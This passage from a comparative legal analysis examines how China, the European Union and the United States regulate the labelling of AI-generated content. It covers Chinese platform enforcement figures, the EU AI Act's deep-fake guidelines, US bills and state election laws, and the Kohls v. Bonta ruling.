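The categories overlap, though, and Xinhua reported that uploaders choose one. An AI-made comic advertisement, for example, is fictional, AI-generated and marketing. If the uploader chooses "marketing information", viewers have to rely on the separate notice required by Article 6 to learn that AI was used. Someone who means to deceive will choose "no label required", but because the order now requires a choice, doing so puts a false statement on record. In July the CAC confirmed that platforms had acted against improperly labelled videos, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026).

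### Enforcement in numbers

According to CAC figures in Yu's article, the main platforms labelled more than 220 million items in distribution during the first four months, while AI services had labelled 150 billion at generation. On 1 September 2026, the first anniversary of the Measures, Beijing's regulator reported that 68 companies in the city had adopted both visible and hidden labels. It counted 597 billion items labelled at generation and over 800 million in distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

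The Beijing count has about 750 labels at generation for every label in distribution. Most chatbot answers probably never leave the chat, so the gap does not mean that platforms missed all the rest. Neither these figures nor Xinhua's earlier count shows what share of the AI content on social media carries a label.

A different weakness of the removal figures is that they mix missing labels with other offences. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, the CAC announced that it had removed more than 540,000 items of illegal AI content and acted against over 13,000 accounts, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*. By September, in a wider campaign against AI misuse, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalised over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)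 lists the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

The April 2026 penalties were specifically about labelling. The CAC's actions against the three platforms included inquiries, orders to fix the problems and warnings, and it also penalised the individuals responsible. Xinhua's report mentions no fines. The Measures leave penalties to other laws.

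Unlabelled clips were still easy to find. ChinaTalk's writer described many of them in February, including views of ancient towns so convincing that his mother asked whether he had visited. In early June, OCPL's author found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a lifestyle platform, and on WeChat's video channels. Neither writer gives a rate, so these are impressions, but the scale of the Chinese internet makes them plausible. According to OCPL, more than 130 million videos are uploaded daily, so the February removals would amount to about 0.4% of one day's uploads.

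AI content goes unlabelled for several reasons. Foreign generators such as Sora and Veo, whose clips are popular in China, do not add the metadata that Chinese platforms check for. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove watermarks. ChinaTalk adds that platforms in fierce competition do not want to be the strictest. Rednote is a partial exception because its business depends on people feeling that they are dealing with other people. From January to April it handled over a million cases of AI misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts.

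One month after the Measures took effect, the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee surveyed internet users. Of the respondents, 76.4% said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought labels helped them identify AI content. The committee has an interest in a good result, and people's belief that labels help is weaker evidence than a test of whether they can now identify AI content.

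### Unclear duties and a widening rule

*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article on the labelling duty, criticises the Measures for imposing overlapping duties on different parties, setting inconsistent standards and providing no rules on relief. For example, if someone makes a clip with Dreamina and posts it on Douyin, the generator, the platform and the uploader may all have to label it, and the Measures do not say how far one party may rely on another. 张 and 李 find the burden badly distributed because model developers have no duty to build in the means of marking, small platforms struggle to check metadata, and users face the same duty whether their content is trivial or risky.

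Both articles propose making the system more selective. 张 and 李 suggest minimal labelling for ordinary users and stricter checks for professional work such as legal analysis, while the other article recommends exceptions that could adapt to new technology.

The official changes of 2026 have mostly widened the duty to label. Since 1 September, AI-made micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, have needed a prominent notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Viewers know that a drama is fiction, so the rule does little to prevent false beliefs about the world, although some viewers might otherwise mistake a generated actor for a real one. On 17 September the broadcasting regulator announced that radio, television and online programmes that use AI must carry a label, according to 中国经营报's *广电总局称严禁AI魔改使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026). The regulator did not limit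 this requirement to programmes that could confuse the public.

In July the CAC consulted for a second time on a larger change, a draft that would fully revise the Internet Information Services Measures. The Measures are a State Council regulation and rank above the CAC's own rules. The summary in 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) includes a duty to label AI-generated content "according to law" but no confusion test. That wording could leave Article 17's condition in place, since Article 17 is part of the law it refers to. The CAC also plans labelling guidance for AI agents and digital humans.

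### The five test items under Chinese rules

| Item | Visible label from the provider | Notice beside the post | Short-video category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cartoon | Unclear, because it depends on whether the test is by item or by service | Yes | AI-generated or fictional |
| Real valley with AI-made clouds | Only if the new sky significantly alters the footage and could confuse | Yes | AI-generated |
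| Realistic clip of an invented flood | Yes | Yes | AI-generated or fictional |
| Influencer's authorised clone selling skincare | Yes | Yes | AI-generated or marketing |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | No | No | None, as the order covers only videos |

Each "yes" for the notice beside the post assumes that the hidden mark survives, the uploader declares AI use or the platform detects it. In the valley example, a new sky is enough to declare, because Article 6 requires platforms to prompt uploaders to say whether a post *includes* AI content. If the filmmaker answers truthfully, the notice would apply to the whole valley, because the three grades measure how sure the platform is and none of them means "partly AI". ChinaTalk's writer found similar clips on Rednote, with real hills under clouds that shifted and morphed unnaturally, and gave them as an example of content that makes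 it unclear what needs a label.

A label would not make the invented flood lawful if someone posted it as news. The 2019 rules and the Deep Synthesis Provisions both prohibit using these technologies to make or spread fake news, and the Provisions require AI services that discover false information to quickly refute it. An uploader who presents the flood as fiction is in a much better legal position.

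Consent from the influencer would not remove the labelling requirement for the clone, because Article 17(1) lists voice imitation and face swapping and makes no exception for people who have agreed. Article 14 of the Provisions requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt their users to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent.

None of these rules applies to the genuine photograph of an old flood. If it were a video that someone else had shot, the uploader would have to mark it as "reposted content". Viewers would then know that the footage was second-hand, but not that the flood happened years ago.

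## The European Union: labels for what would falsely appear authentic

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires visible labels only on deep fakes and on AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This is much narrower than a headline such as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) suggests. European law also has no equivalent of the notice that Chinese platforms must place beside any post they know or suspect to be AI-made.

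### Four criteria for a deep fake

Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as an image, audio clip or video that AI has generated or manipulated. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and a person who encounters it must be liable to take it, wrongly, for something authentic or truthful. The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 divide this definition into four criteria, and content is a deep fake only if it meets all of them.

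The first criterion is resemblance. A recital to the Act calls for an "appreciable" likeness, which the Commission interprets as a high degree of similarity, though not an exact copy. The deployer has to compare the content with its subject and consider how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

The Commission interprets the second criterion, "existing", more broadly than the others. A subject meets it if it exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A photorealistic depiction of an invented woman therefore counts, as does one of a flood in a town that has never flooded. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided fall outside the rule, provided they have no potential to mislead.

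The Commission's reading is open to challenge. Taken strictly, "existing" would limit the rule to identifiable people, places and events, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether it does. The Commission relies on the law's purpose of reducing impersonation, deception and fraud. That is a good argument, because an invented flood can mislead people as badly as a faked recording of a real one. But lawmakers wrote "existing", and on the Commission's reading the word excludes little except fantasy. Because the guidelines are not binding, a company fined over a clip of an invented person could ask the courts to read the word strictly.

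The wide reading also makes resemblance harder to test, since nobody can compare a clip with a flood that never happened. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who applied the guidelines to 500 social media posts, instead asked whether each post realistically imitated a genuine recording. This is sensible, but it comes close to testing for photorealism, which the Commission does not consider decisive on its own.

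The third criterion, the list of subjects, covers almost everything that a camera or microphone could record. "Persons" includes voices and realistic avatars not modelled on a real person, and "entities" means animals and other living things. The list also includes objects, places and events.

Whether content counts as a deep fake therefore depends mostly on the fourth criterion, false appearance. Content meets this criterion if it falsely appears authentic or truthful, so a clip can be a deep fake even if everything said in it is correct. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The message may be accurate and sincere, but the chief executive never recorded it.

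The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| | Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating |
| Films | Fully AI-generated actors; actors whom AI has made younger | Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie or ancient city |
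| Advertising | A product that looks better than it does in real life | A real car against AI-generated scenery, if the car's appearance and use are accurate; mice arguing about cheese |
| Factual material | A false depiction of people or events in a documentary | A science presenter in the mountains, with an animated background that shows glaciers retreating |
| Politics and history | A person resembling a politician, giving a speech | A cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event |

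### Whose impression counts

Under the AI Act, a company need not disclose that a chatbot is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission rejects this average-person standard for deep fakes. Deployers must consider the range of people likely to see the content, and if children, older people or those with little digital experience would take it for real, that may be enough to require a label. On an open social network, this is a low threshold. Rijsbosch and colleagues accordingly judged each post as a viewer with low digital literacy would see it, after one viewing at normal speed.

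The final guidelines limit this in two ways. Deployers need not consider people whom the content reaches only because others passed it on unforeseeably, for example from a corporate newsletter. Content also may not give a false appearance if its likely audience does not expect it to be authentic or truthful, the standard example being special effects in a film.

The deployer's intention is irrelevant because the definition refers to how content would appear to a person. The company may have used the chief executive's avatar only to save an hour in a studio, but employees who take the video for a recording are just as mistaken as if the company had meant to fool them. A test of intention would also let people avoid the label by calling a clip a joke. The Commission keeps the concept of a deep fake separate from deception in EU consumer law, so an advertisement can be a deep fake without being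 an unfair commercial practice.

### From the May draft to the final text

The European Commission (2026) published a draft of the guidelines for consultation in May 2026. The law firm Reed Smith describes the changes since then as "evolution, not revolution", which is fair for the definition of a deep fake. The draft already covered subjects that "can exist or could have existed", so the wide reading of "existing" was not new in July. The final text adds "plausibly", which narrows that reading slightly.

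It adds that impossible subjects are exempt only if they could not mislead anyone. This could matter for fraud. A generator that runs forever without fuel is physically impossible, but a video of one might persuade someone to invest.

The two limits on the audience are also new, and both favour deployers. The final text is stricter for advertisers in one respect, because its list of deep fakes now includes product images that mislead people about how the product looks or works. The most significant change is that the final text drops the draft's requirement for private individuals to label some of their public posts.

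### Art, satire and advertising

Deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works still need a disclosure, but the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil the work. The Commission leaves the form to the deployer, who can consider the type of work, its setting and its audience.

The exception partly overlaps with the fourth criterion, since content that nobody expects to be authentic isn't a deep fake. The lighter duty applies to works that are clearly fictional but could still mislead people about how they were made. Viewers of a feature film know that the story is invented, but they may not know that a dead actor in it is a digital replica. That film needs the lighter disclosure, while a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie needs no label.

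"Evidently" means evident to the people who see the content. The relevant signs are its style, where it appears and what the audience expects there. The Commission interprets the categories strictly and treats content that is both creative and informative as informative. A manipulated image of a politician in a scene that humorously criticises his policies qualifies for the lighter duty, but realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on public social media do not.

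Advertising is harder to classify. The draft excluded content with a *primarily* informative or commercial purpose from the lighter treatment, but the final text excludes only content that is *exclusively* informative or commercial. A comic advertisement with a de-aged film star may now qualify, but a video in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product needs the full label if it only shows what the product does.

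The lighter duty changes only the form of the disclosure. A satirist who uses someone's face must still respect that person's data-protection rights, and a film-maker must still get any copyright permission required.

### Text on matters of public interest

The rule for text applies whether or not the text is deceptive. It covers text that AI has generated or altered and that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety or the economy. "Published" means available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of people, so a message to a small private group does not count.

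An AI-generated storm warning from a weather institute needs a label if no human has reviewed it, even if the forecast is completely accurate. AI-written advertising copy needs one only if it makes claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

The label is unnecessary if two conditions hold. People must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission sets a fairly demanding standard for the review:

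- The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance, which includes checking the facts.
- A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval does not count, nor does the mere existence of an editorial policy.
- If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.
- Readers must be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

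An AI-generated report on a council meeting could therefore appear without a label once an editor has checked it properly. If the newspaper illustrates the report with a realistic AI picture of the meeting, the picture needs a label even if an editor has approved it, because the exception covers only text.

The exception makes sense if the purpose is accuracy. An editor can correct a false sentence, and once the sentence is right, readers may not care who drafted it. A generated picture of a meeting is a false record even if the meeting took place. But the exception also prevents readers from inferring from a missing label that a person wrote the article.

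The timing rules differ too. Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if someone posts them later. For text, the date of publication counts, so an article generated by AI in July but published in September falls under the rule.

### Who owes the duty

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use the AI system. If an advertising agency's designer makes a deep fake at work, the agency is the deployer. A company that commissions the advertisement is not a deployer if it doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI. Deployers outside the EU also have the duty if they foresee that people in the Union will see the result, as when they post a deep fake on the open internet.

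People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, and the Commission changed its position on how far the exemption extends. Suppose a resident makes a realistic video of the town's mayor announcing the sale of a public park and posts it to criticise her policies.

Under the May draft, the resident would have had to label the video. The European Commission reasoned that a publicly available deep fake that may affect debate on matters of public interest is not a "purely personal" activity, and gave the example of a deep fake of a mayor. It also excluded criminal activity from the exemption. The final guidelines omit both passages. Their list of exempt uses includes deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, so the resident does not have to label the video.

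The resident would be covered if they did the same thing for a rival politician's campaign organisation, because the rules cover people who act on behalf of a professional deployer. They would probably also be covered if they regularly earned money from the account, since the Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional. Viewers would see the same clip in each case and may have no way of knowing which kind of person posted it.

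The wording of the Act gives some support to each version. Article 2(10) exempts only a "purely personal" activity, and a public attack on a mayor's policies is hardly purely personal. The Act also aims to protect democratic processes, which a fake announcement could damage no matter who posts it. On the other hand, Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional users from the definition of a deployer and omits the word "purely". The draft would also have exposed ordinary citizens to a system of fines designed for businesses and left them to decide whether a joke about a mayor was evidently satirical.

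I think the final version is more workable than the draft, but it leaves a large gap. Rijsbosch and colleagues observe that the exemption could apply to a large share of social media users, and the final guidelines support that view. Most of the deep fakes people see may still not be exempt, because businesses, political parties, media companies and influencers who earn regularly remain covered, and some of them have very large audiences. For deep fakes from exempt users, the law relies on the provider's machine-readable mark and on the platform. A court could still prefer the draft's reading of "purely personal".

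### Very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. Platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections, public security and public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure, which is to prominently mark images, audio and video that resemble existing subjects and falsely appear authentic or truthful, and to give users an easy way to indicate such content.

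This wording closely resembles the deep fake definition but does not mention AI, so it also covers a conventionally edited photograph, or video-game footage that someone passes off as a real battle. It applies regardless of who made the content, so a platform could label the resident's video of the mayor even though the resident had no duty to label it.

The DSA lets a platform reduce the risk by means other than labelling, as long as its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further and recommend clear labels that stay attached when users share a post on the same platform. A platform may depart from this recommendation, but it would then have to show that its alternative works.

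Platforms report removing synthetic media far more often than labelling it. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions and found about 153 million entries for synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Of these, about 130 million recorded removals and 19 million recorded demotions, which reduce how many people see a post. Only 1.4 million, less than 1%, recorded labels. Sekwenz cautions that the figures do not show how often platforms label content outside the database, or that content was restricted because it was synthetic. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked at posts directly and found platform labels on only 33% of the deep fakes they identified in high-risk contexts.

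Both laws apply when a business posts a deep fake on a large platform. If the platform's labelling tool clearly discloses that AI made or altered the content, the business can use it to meet its duty under the AI Act. If the business doesn't use the tool, it is still responsible for disclosure.

### Icons and placement

The voluntary Code by Bontcheva and colleagues has a section for deployers that covers deep fakes and public-interest text and adds no duties to those in the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

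An annex to the Code offers three free icons. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes a basic icon for general disclosure, one for content that AI created entirely without human editorial control, and one for existing human-made content that AI has partly altered. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, says that the text labels beside them read "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED", and that the icons were tested with users in several member states. The Slovenian regulator AKOS has produced Slovenian versions. Companies may use a different design, but the duty to label remains.

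The icons label how content was made, and some content fits neither of the specific ones well. If an editor assembles a video from AI-generated shots, a person has controlled the result, but there was no human-made original for AI to modify, so the basic icon is presumably the right choice. A filmmaker who replaces the sky and one who replaces the person speaking could both use the "modified" icon, although the second change matters far more. In the March draft of the Code, which Sekwenz analysed, the basic icon could come with customised text or an interactive layer explaining what AI had altered and where.

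Viewers must be able to notice and understand the label, whatever its design, when they first encounter the content. A disclosure in the terms of use is not enough. If people may join a video halfway through, a notice at the beginning needs a later reminder where possible.

### Penalties and the first four months

The maximum fine is the same as for missing machine-readable marks. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Intention doesn't affect whether content needs a label, but authorities consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional when they set the fine. They also consider its seriousness and duration, and may reduce the fine for a deployer that has followed the Code.

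Labelling unlawful content does not make it lawful. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine for breaching this ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a missing label.

National authorities do most of the supervision of Article 50(4). The EU's AI Office has authority only when the same company provides both the model and the system and is also the deployer. In principle, anyone who suspects a breach may complain. But the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that on 6 August, four days after the rules took effect, Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor, so Danes had no national route for complaints.

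No fine or formal decision under Article 50(4) appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising after four months, and authorities may be investigating cases without announcing them. The Commission's examples, including its broad reading of "existing", are therefore still untested.

### The five test items under EU rules

| Item | Visible label from a professional deployer | Possible platform label under the DSA |
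|---|---|---|
| AI cartoon | No | No |
| Real valley with AI-made clouds | No in a music video; probably yes in a weather report | Only if the clip would falsely appear authentic or truthful |
| Realistic clip of an invented flood | Yes | Yes |
| Influencer's authorised clone selling skincare | Yes, in full | Yes |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | No | No |

The valley example has two answers because the Commission distinguishes aesthetic changes from edits to news images. If a broadcaster buys the finished clip and uses it as evidence of yesterday's weather, the AI Act might not require either party to label it, because the filmmaker may not have foreseen that use and the broadcaster did not use the AI system. Media law or professional rules might still require a label.

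If the Commission's reading of "existing" stands, the flood clip needs a label even if the town in it is fictional. A private person may post the same clip without a label.

The influencer's clone resembles one of the Commission's examples, an AI-generated depiction of a celebrity influencer in an advertisement. Article 50(4) makes no exception for her consent. If an agency produced the video and decided how to use AI, it has to label the video. The skincare brand that commissioned the video has no duty under this article unless it took part in those decisions.

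Neither law applies to the genuine photograph, because nobody generated or manipulated it. But if a news site uses AI to write a caption claiming that the flood happened this morning and publishes it without human review, the text rule requires a label.

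## The United States: material deception and free speech

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal duty to label synthetic media. The one deepfake law Congress has passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a notice. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills, showed no other AI measure as enacted by 3 August. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported in late October that the use of AI in politics was still unregulated at federal level.

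State legislatures have acted instead, mainly on elections. Their laws usually apply only to media that meets a test of deception. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's laws for violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

### What Congress has proposed

The most detailed labelling bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*. Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 June 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate record. AI companies would have to put a visible label in the content and add a machine-readable mark identifying the system, its version, and the date and time. Platforms with at least 10 million monthly users in the country, or more than $1.5 billion in revenue, would have to tell viewers which content is marked and leave the marks intact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC),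 the consumer protection agency, would enforce these duties.

In *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis, Schatz described the bill as simple and said that any digital content made by AI should carry a label. The bill's text is much narrower. It is harm-conditional because it applies only if AI materially changes the meaning a reasonable person would take from the content, and if that person would also believe that generative AI had not made it.

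The Senate bill applies the same condition to the hidden mark, unlike the rules in China, the EU and California. Before anyone had posted a picture, a company would have to predict how a reasonable person would react to it. I expect most companies would mark everything, since the bill penalises false AI labels only on content that AI did not make or substantially modify. Putting visible labels on everything would be less attractive, because customers would see the clutter.

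The Authors Guild endorsed the bill, arguing that readers deserve to know whether a person wrote what they are reading. But the bill covers only images, video and audio. For text, a working group would merely make recommendations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026) comes closer to universal marking, despite its title. Its stated purpose is to require disclosure on all audio and visual content that generative AI has created or substantially modified. The bill went to two committees on 23 April. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, and the duties would start 90 days after the rules took effect, according to S&P Global. Companies that followed industry guidelines approved by the FTC would count as compliant.

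An older proposal, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, would have required disclosures on realistic false depictions of people. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and none became law. Steptoe's August list contains no successor under that name. The table sorts the two labelling bills by trigger, along with four bills from Steptoe's list that deal only with elections or government publications:

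| Bill | What it would do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8479) | Require disclosure on audio and visual content | Universal |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act (H.R. 9922) | Require a statement in certain election communications | Universal within those communications, if an image, audio or video is substantially AI-generated |
| REAL Act (H.R. 6571) | Require disclosure in federal officials' publications | Universal within those publications |
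| AI Labeling Act (S. 4915) | Require a visible label and a hidden mark | Harm-conditional |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 5272, S. 1213) | Ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates | Harm-conditional |
| FAIR Elections Act (S. 4774) | Ban false AI-generated election media | Harm-conditional |

The last two bills are bans, so a label would matter only if it stopped the content from being deceptive. None of the six had become law by early December, and any not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

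### The usual election test

State election laws on deepfakes typically apply only if the content is deceptive, often by the standard of a reasonable viewer, and the person distributing it has the knowledge or intent the law specifies. Many cover only a set period before the vote, and many treat satire separately. Some laws prohibit the content, while others allow it with a disclosure.

California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, was one of the most elaborate state laws on deceptive election media. It covered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The content also had to show something false about a candidate, an official or the voting process, and be reasonably likely to damage the candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* says the ban applied to people who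 distributed the content knowingly and with malice. In this area of law, malice usually means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

Texas passed a shorter law in 2019. It makes it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) mixes the two approaches:

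| Element | California's AB 2839 | Texas's 2019 law | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view counts | A reasonable person's | The maker's, who must intend to deceive | A reasonable person's, given where the item appears |
| Knowledge or intent | Knowing distribution, with malice | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowing distribution, with intent to influence an election or raise funds |
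| Likely harm | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Period | 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after | Within 30 days of an election | None |
| Satire | Allowed with a prescribed disclaimer | No exception | Exempt, with no disclaimer |

Whether a definition depends on the maker's intent or the viewer's impression matters most for satire. A satirist who expects everyone to get the joke does not intend to deceive, so the Texas definition would not cover the video, but California's could if a reasonable viewer missed the joke. The reasonable-person test is also harder to meet than the European Commission's, which takes account of viewers who are easier to fool.

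A Massachusetts Senate proposal, *Senate No. 2631*, goes further than any of these by covering election communications in any medium, including writing. It could therefore apply to a false caption under a genuine photograph.

### What the First Amendment allows

American courts first ask whether a law regulates speech because of its content. If it does, they normally apply strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. Under this test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

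In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies. The exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, generally depend on harm to someone or a benefit to the speaker. A labelling law with a narrow trigger is therefore easier to defend, because it stays closer to those exceptions and covers less protected speech.

Laws that require people to say something also raise First Amendment issues, because speakers normally decide what to say and what to leave out. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most compelled statements, including factual ones, but are more lenient in two areas that matter for labels. They apply a lower standard, exacting scrutiny, to laws requiring disclosure of who pays for election campaigns. And since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial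 information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

Requiring a label can therefore be lawful for a skincare advertisement and unlawful for a political video, even if the label's wording is identical. European law makes no comparable distinction. It allows satire a lighter form of disclosure but still requires disclosure.

### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her seem to call herself a diversity hire. He had labelled it a parody, but Newsom condemned it. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, records that he sued minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655. The satirical site the Babylon Bee and others later joined the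 litigation.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he held it unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs.

The judge accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The evidence included robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote. The law failed because of how it pursued that interest.

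Part of the problem was that AB 2839 punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal, while one of the candidate rescuing a child from a river would not be. Mendez treated this as viewpoint discrimination, which courts regard as especially serious. The law also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. Limiting a law to harmful content can make it weaker in court if the limit favours one side of a political argument.

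The law was also broader than fraud or defamation. It required only that harm be reasonably likely, and anyone who received the content could sue, even someone who merely disagreed with it. Mendez listed several narrower options:

- ban only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting
- ban only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation
- let only the candidates whom the speech has harmed sue
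- rely on existing laws, such as those on defamation and privacy, and on fact-checking and public education

The ruling on labels may matter most beyond California. AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a label stating that it had been manipulated for that purpose. The required lettering was so large that the label would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". His decision did not rest on size alone, because in his view even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A modest label on political satire would therefore still need a strong justification.

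He also found the law too vague. According to the institute's account, California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it. That admission undermines a law that requires ordinary people to predict what a reasonable viewer will believe.

### California's reply

The state argued that AB 2839 did not cover obvious parody, because parodists do not present their work as an authentic record. This is a fair reading of the definition, but the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. Satire is often funny because the imitation is good, so a test of realism will tend to cover some of it.

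It also compared the disclaimer to campaign-finance disclosure, which would have made the lower standard apply. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists work in a creative setting. I think the comparison fits a conventional campaign advertisement, which already has to name its sponsor, better than he allowed, but it fits a comedian's video less well, and AB 2839 did not distinguish between the two.

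California's best argument came from its expert, who testified that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counteract them. If a fake robocall goes out the evening before a vote, a correction the next afternoon is of little use. But Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who said that tools such as X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already in use and could work at scale. The use of these tools is weak evidence that corrections arrive in time, but the state had the burden of proof. The 120-day period also weakened the state's case, because it covered many weeks in which a candidate could answer a fake.

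The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, supported California. It cited laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". A statute closer to those laws might fare better in court. The federal Protect Elections bill meets some of the objections because only the candidate depicted could sue, satire would need no disclaimer, and it would treat flattering deepfakes the same as unflattering ones. But it would still regulate political speech by its content and treat news organisations differently.

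AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, Mendez struck it down on a different ground, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

California appealed on 19 September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. No decision appears to have come by early December. The institute's summary of the plaintiffs' March brief deals with AB 2655, so the appeal may not affect the ruling on AB 2839. Mendez's ruling does not bind judges in other states, and Kohls has a separate case against Minnesota's law.

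Laws that require companies to disclose facts about their own products may fare better. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to describe their training data, and that the developer xAI appealed. Rules on machine-readable marks resemble that law more than a requirement to put a disclaimer on a comedian's video, although no ruling in either case settles the point.

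### New York's law on synthetic performers

New York has used the greater freedom states have to regulate advertising. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its synthetic performer law, S.8420-A, on 11 December 2025, according to Tech Counsel Tracker's *AI State Legislation*. The law requires anyone who makes an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains.

The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure, made with generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular one. An advertisement must therefore be labelled if it gives the impression that such a figure is a person performing, without proof that it misleads people about the product or that a viewer would have chosen differently. The law exempts audio-only advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a real performer's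 words.

This makes the law fairly easy to apply, because an advertiser usually knows whether it hired an actor. Oddly, it also means that an invented model selling skincare needs a disclosure under this law, but an AI replica of a famous influencer does not, because viewers can recognise her. Viewers of either ad may wrongly believe that someone stood in front of a camera. The definition makes more sense if the main concern is that invented performers will replace human ones.

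### Federal attempts to override state laws

On the day Hochul signed that law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, and it directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

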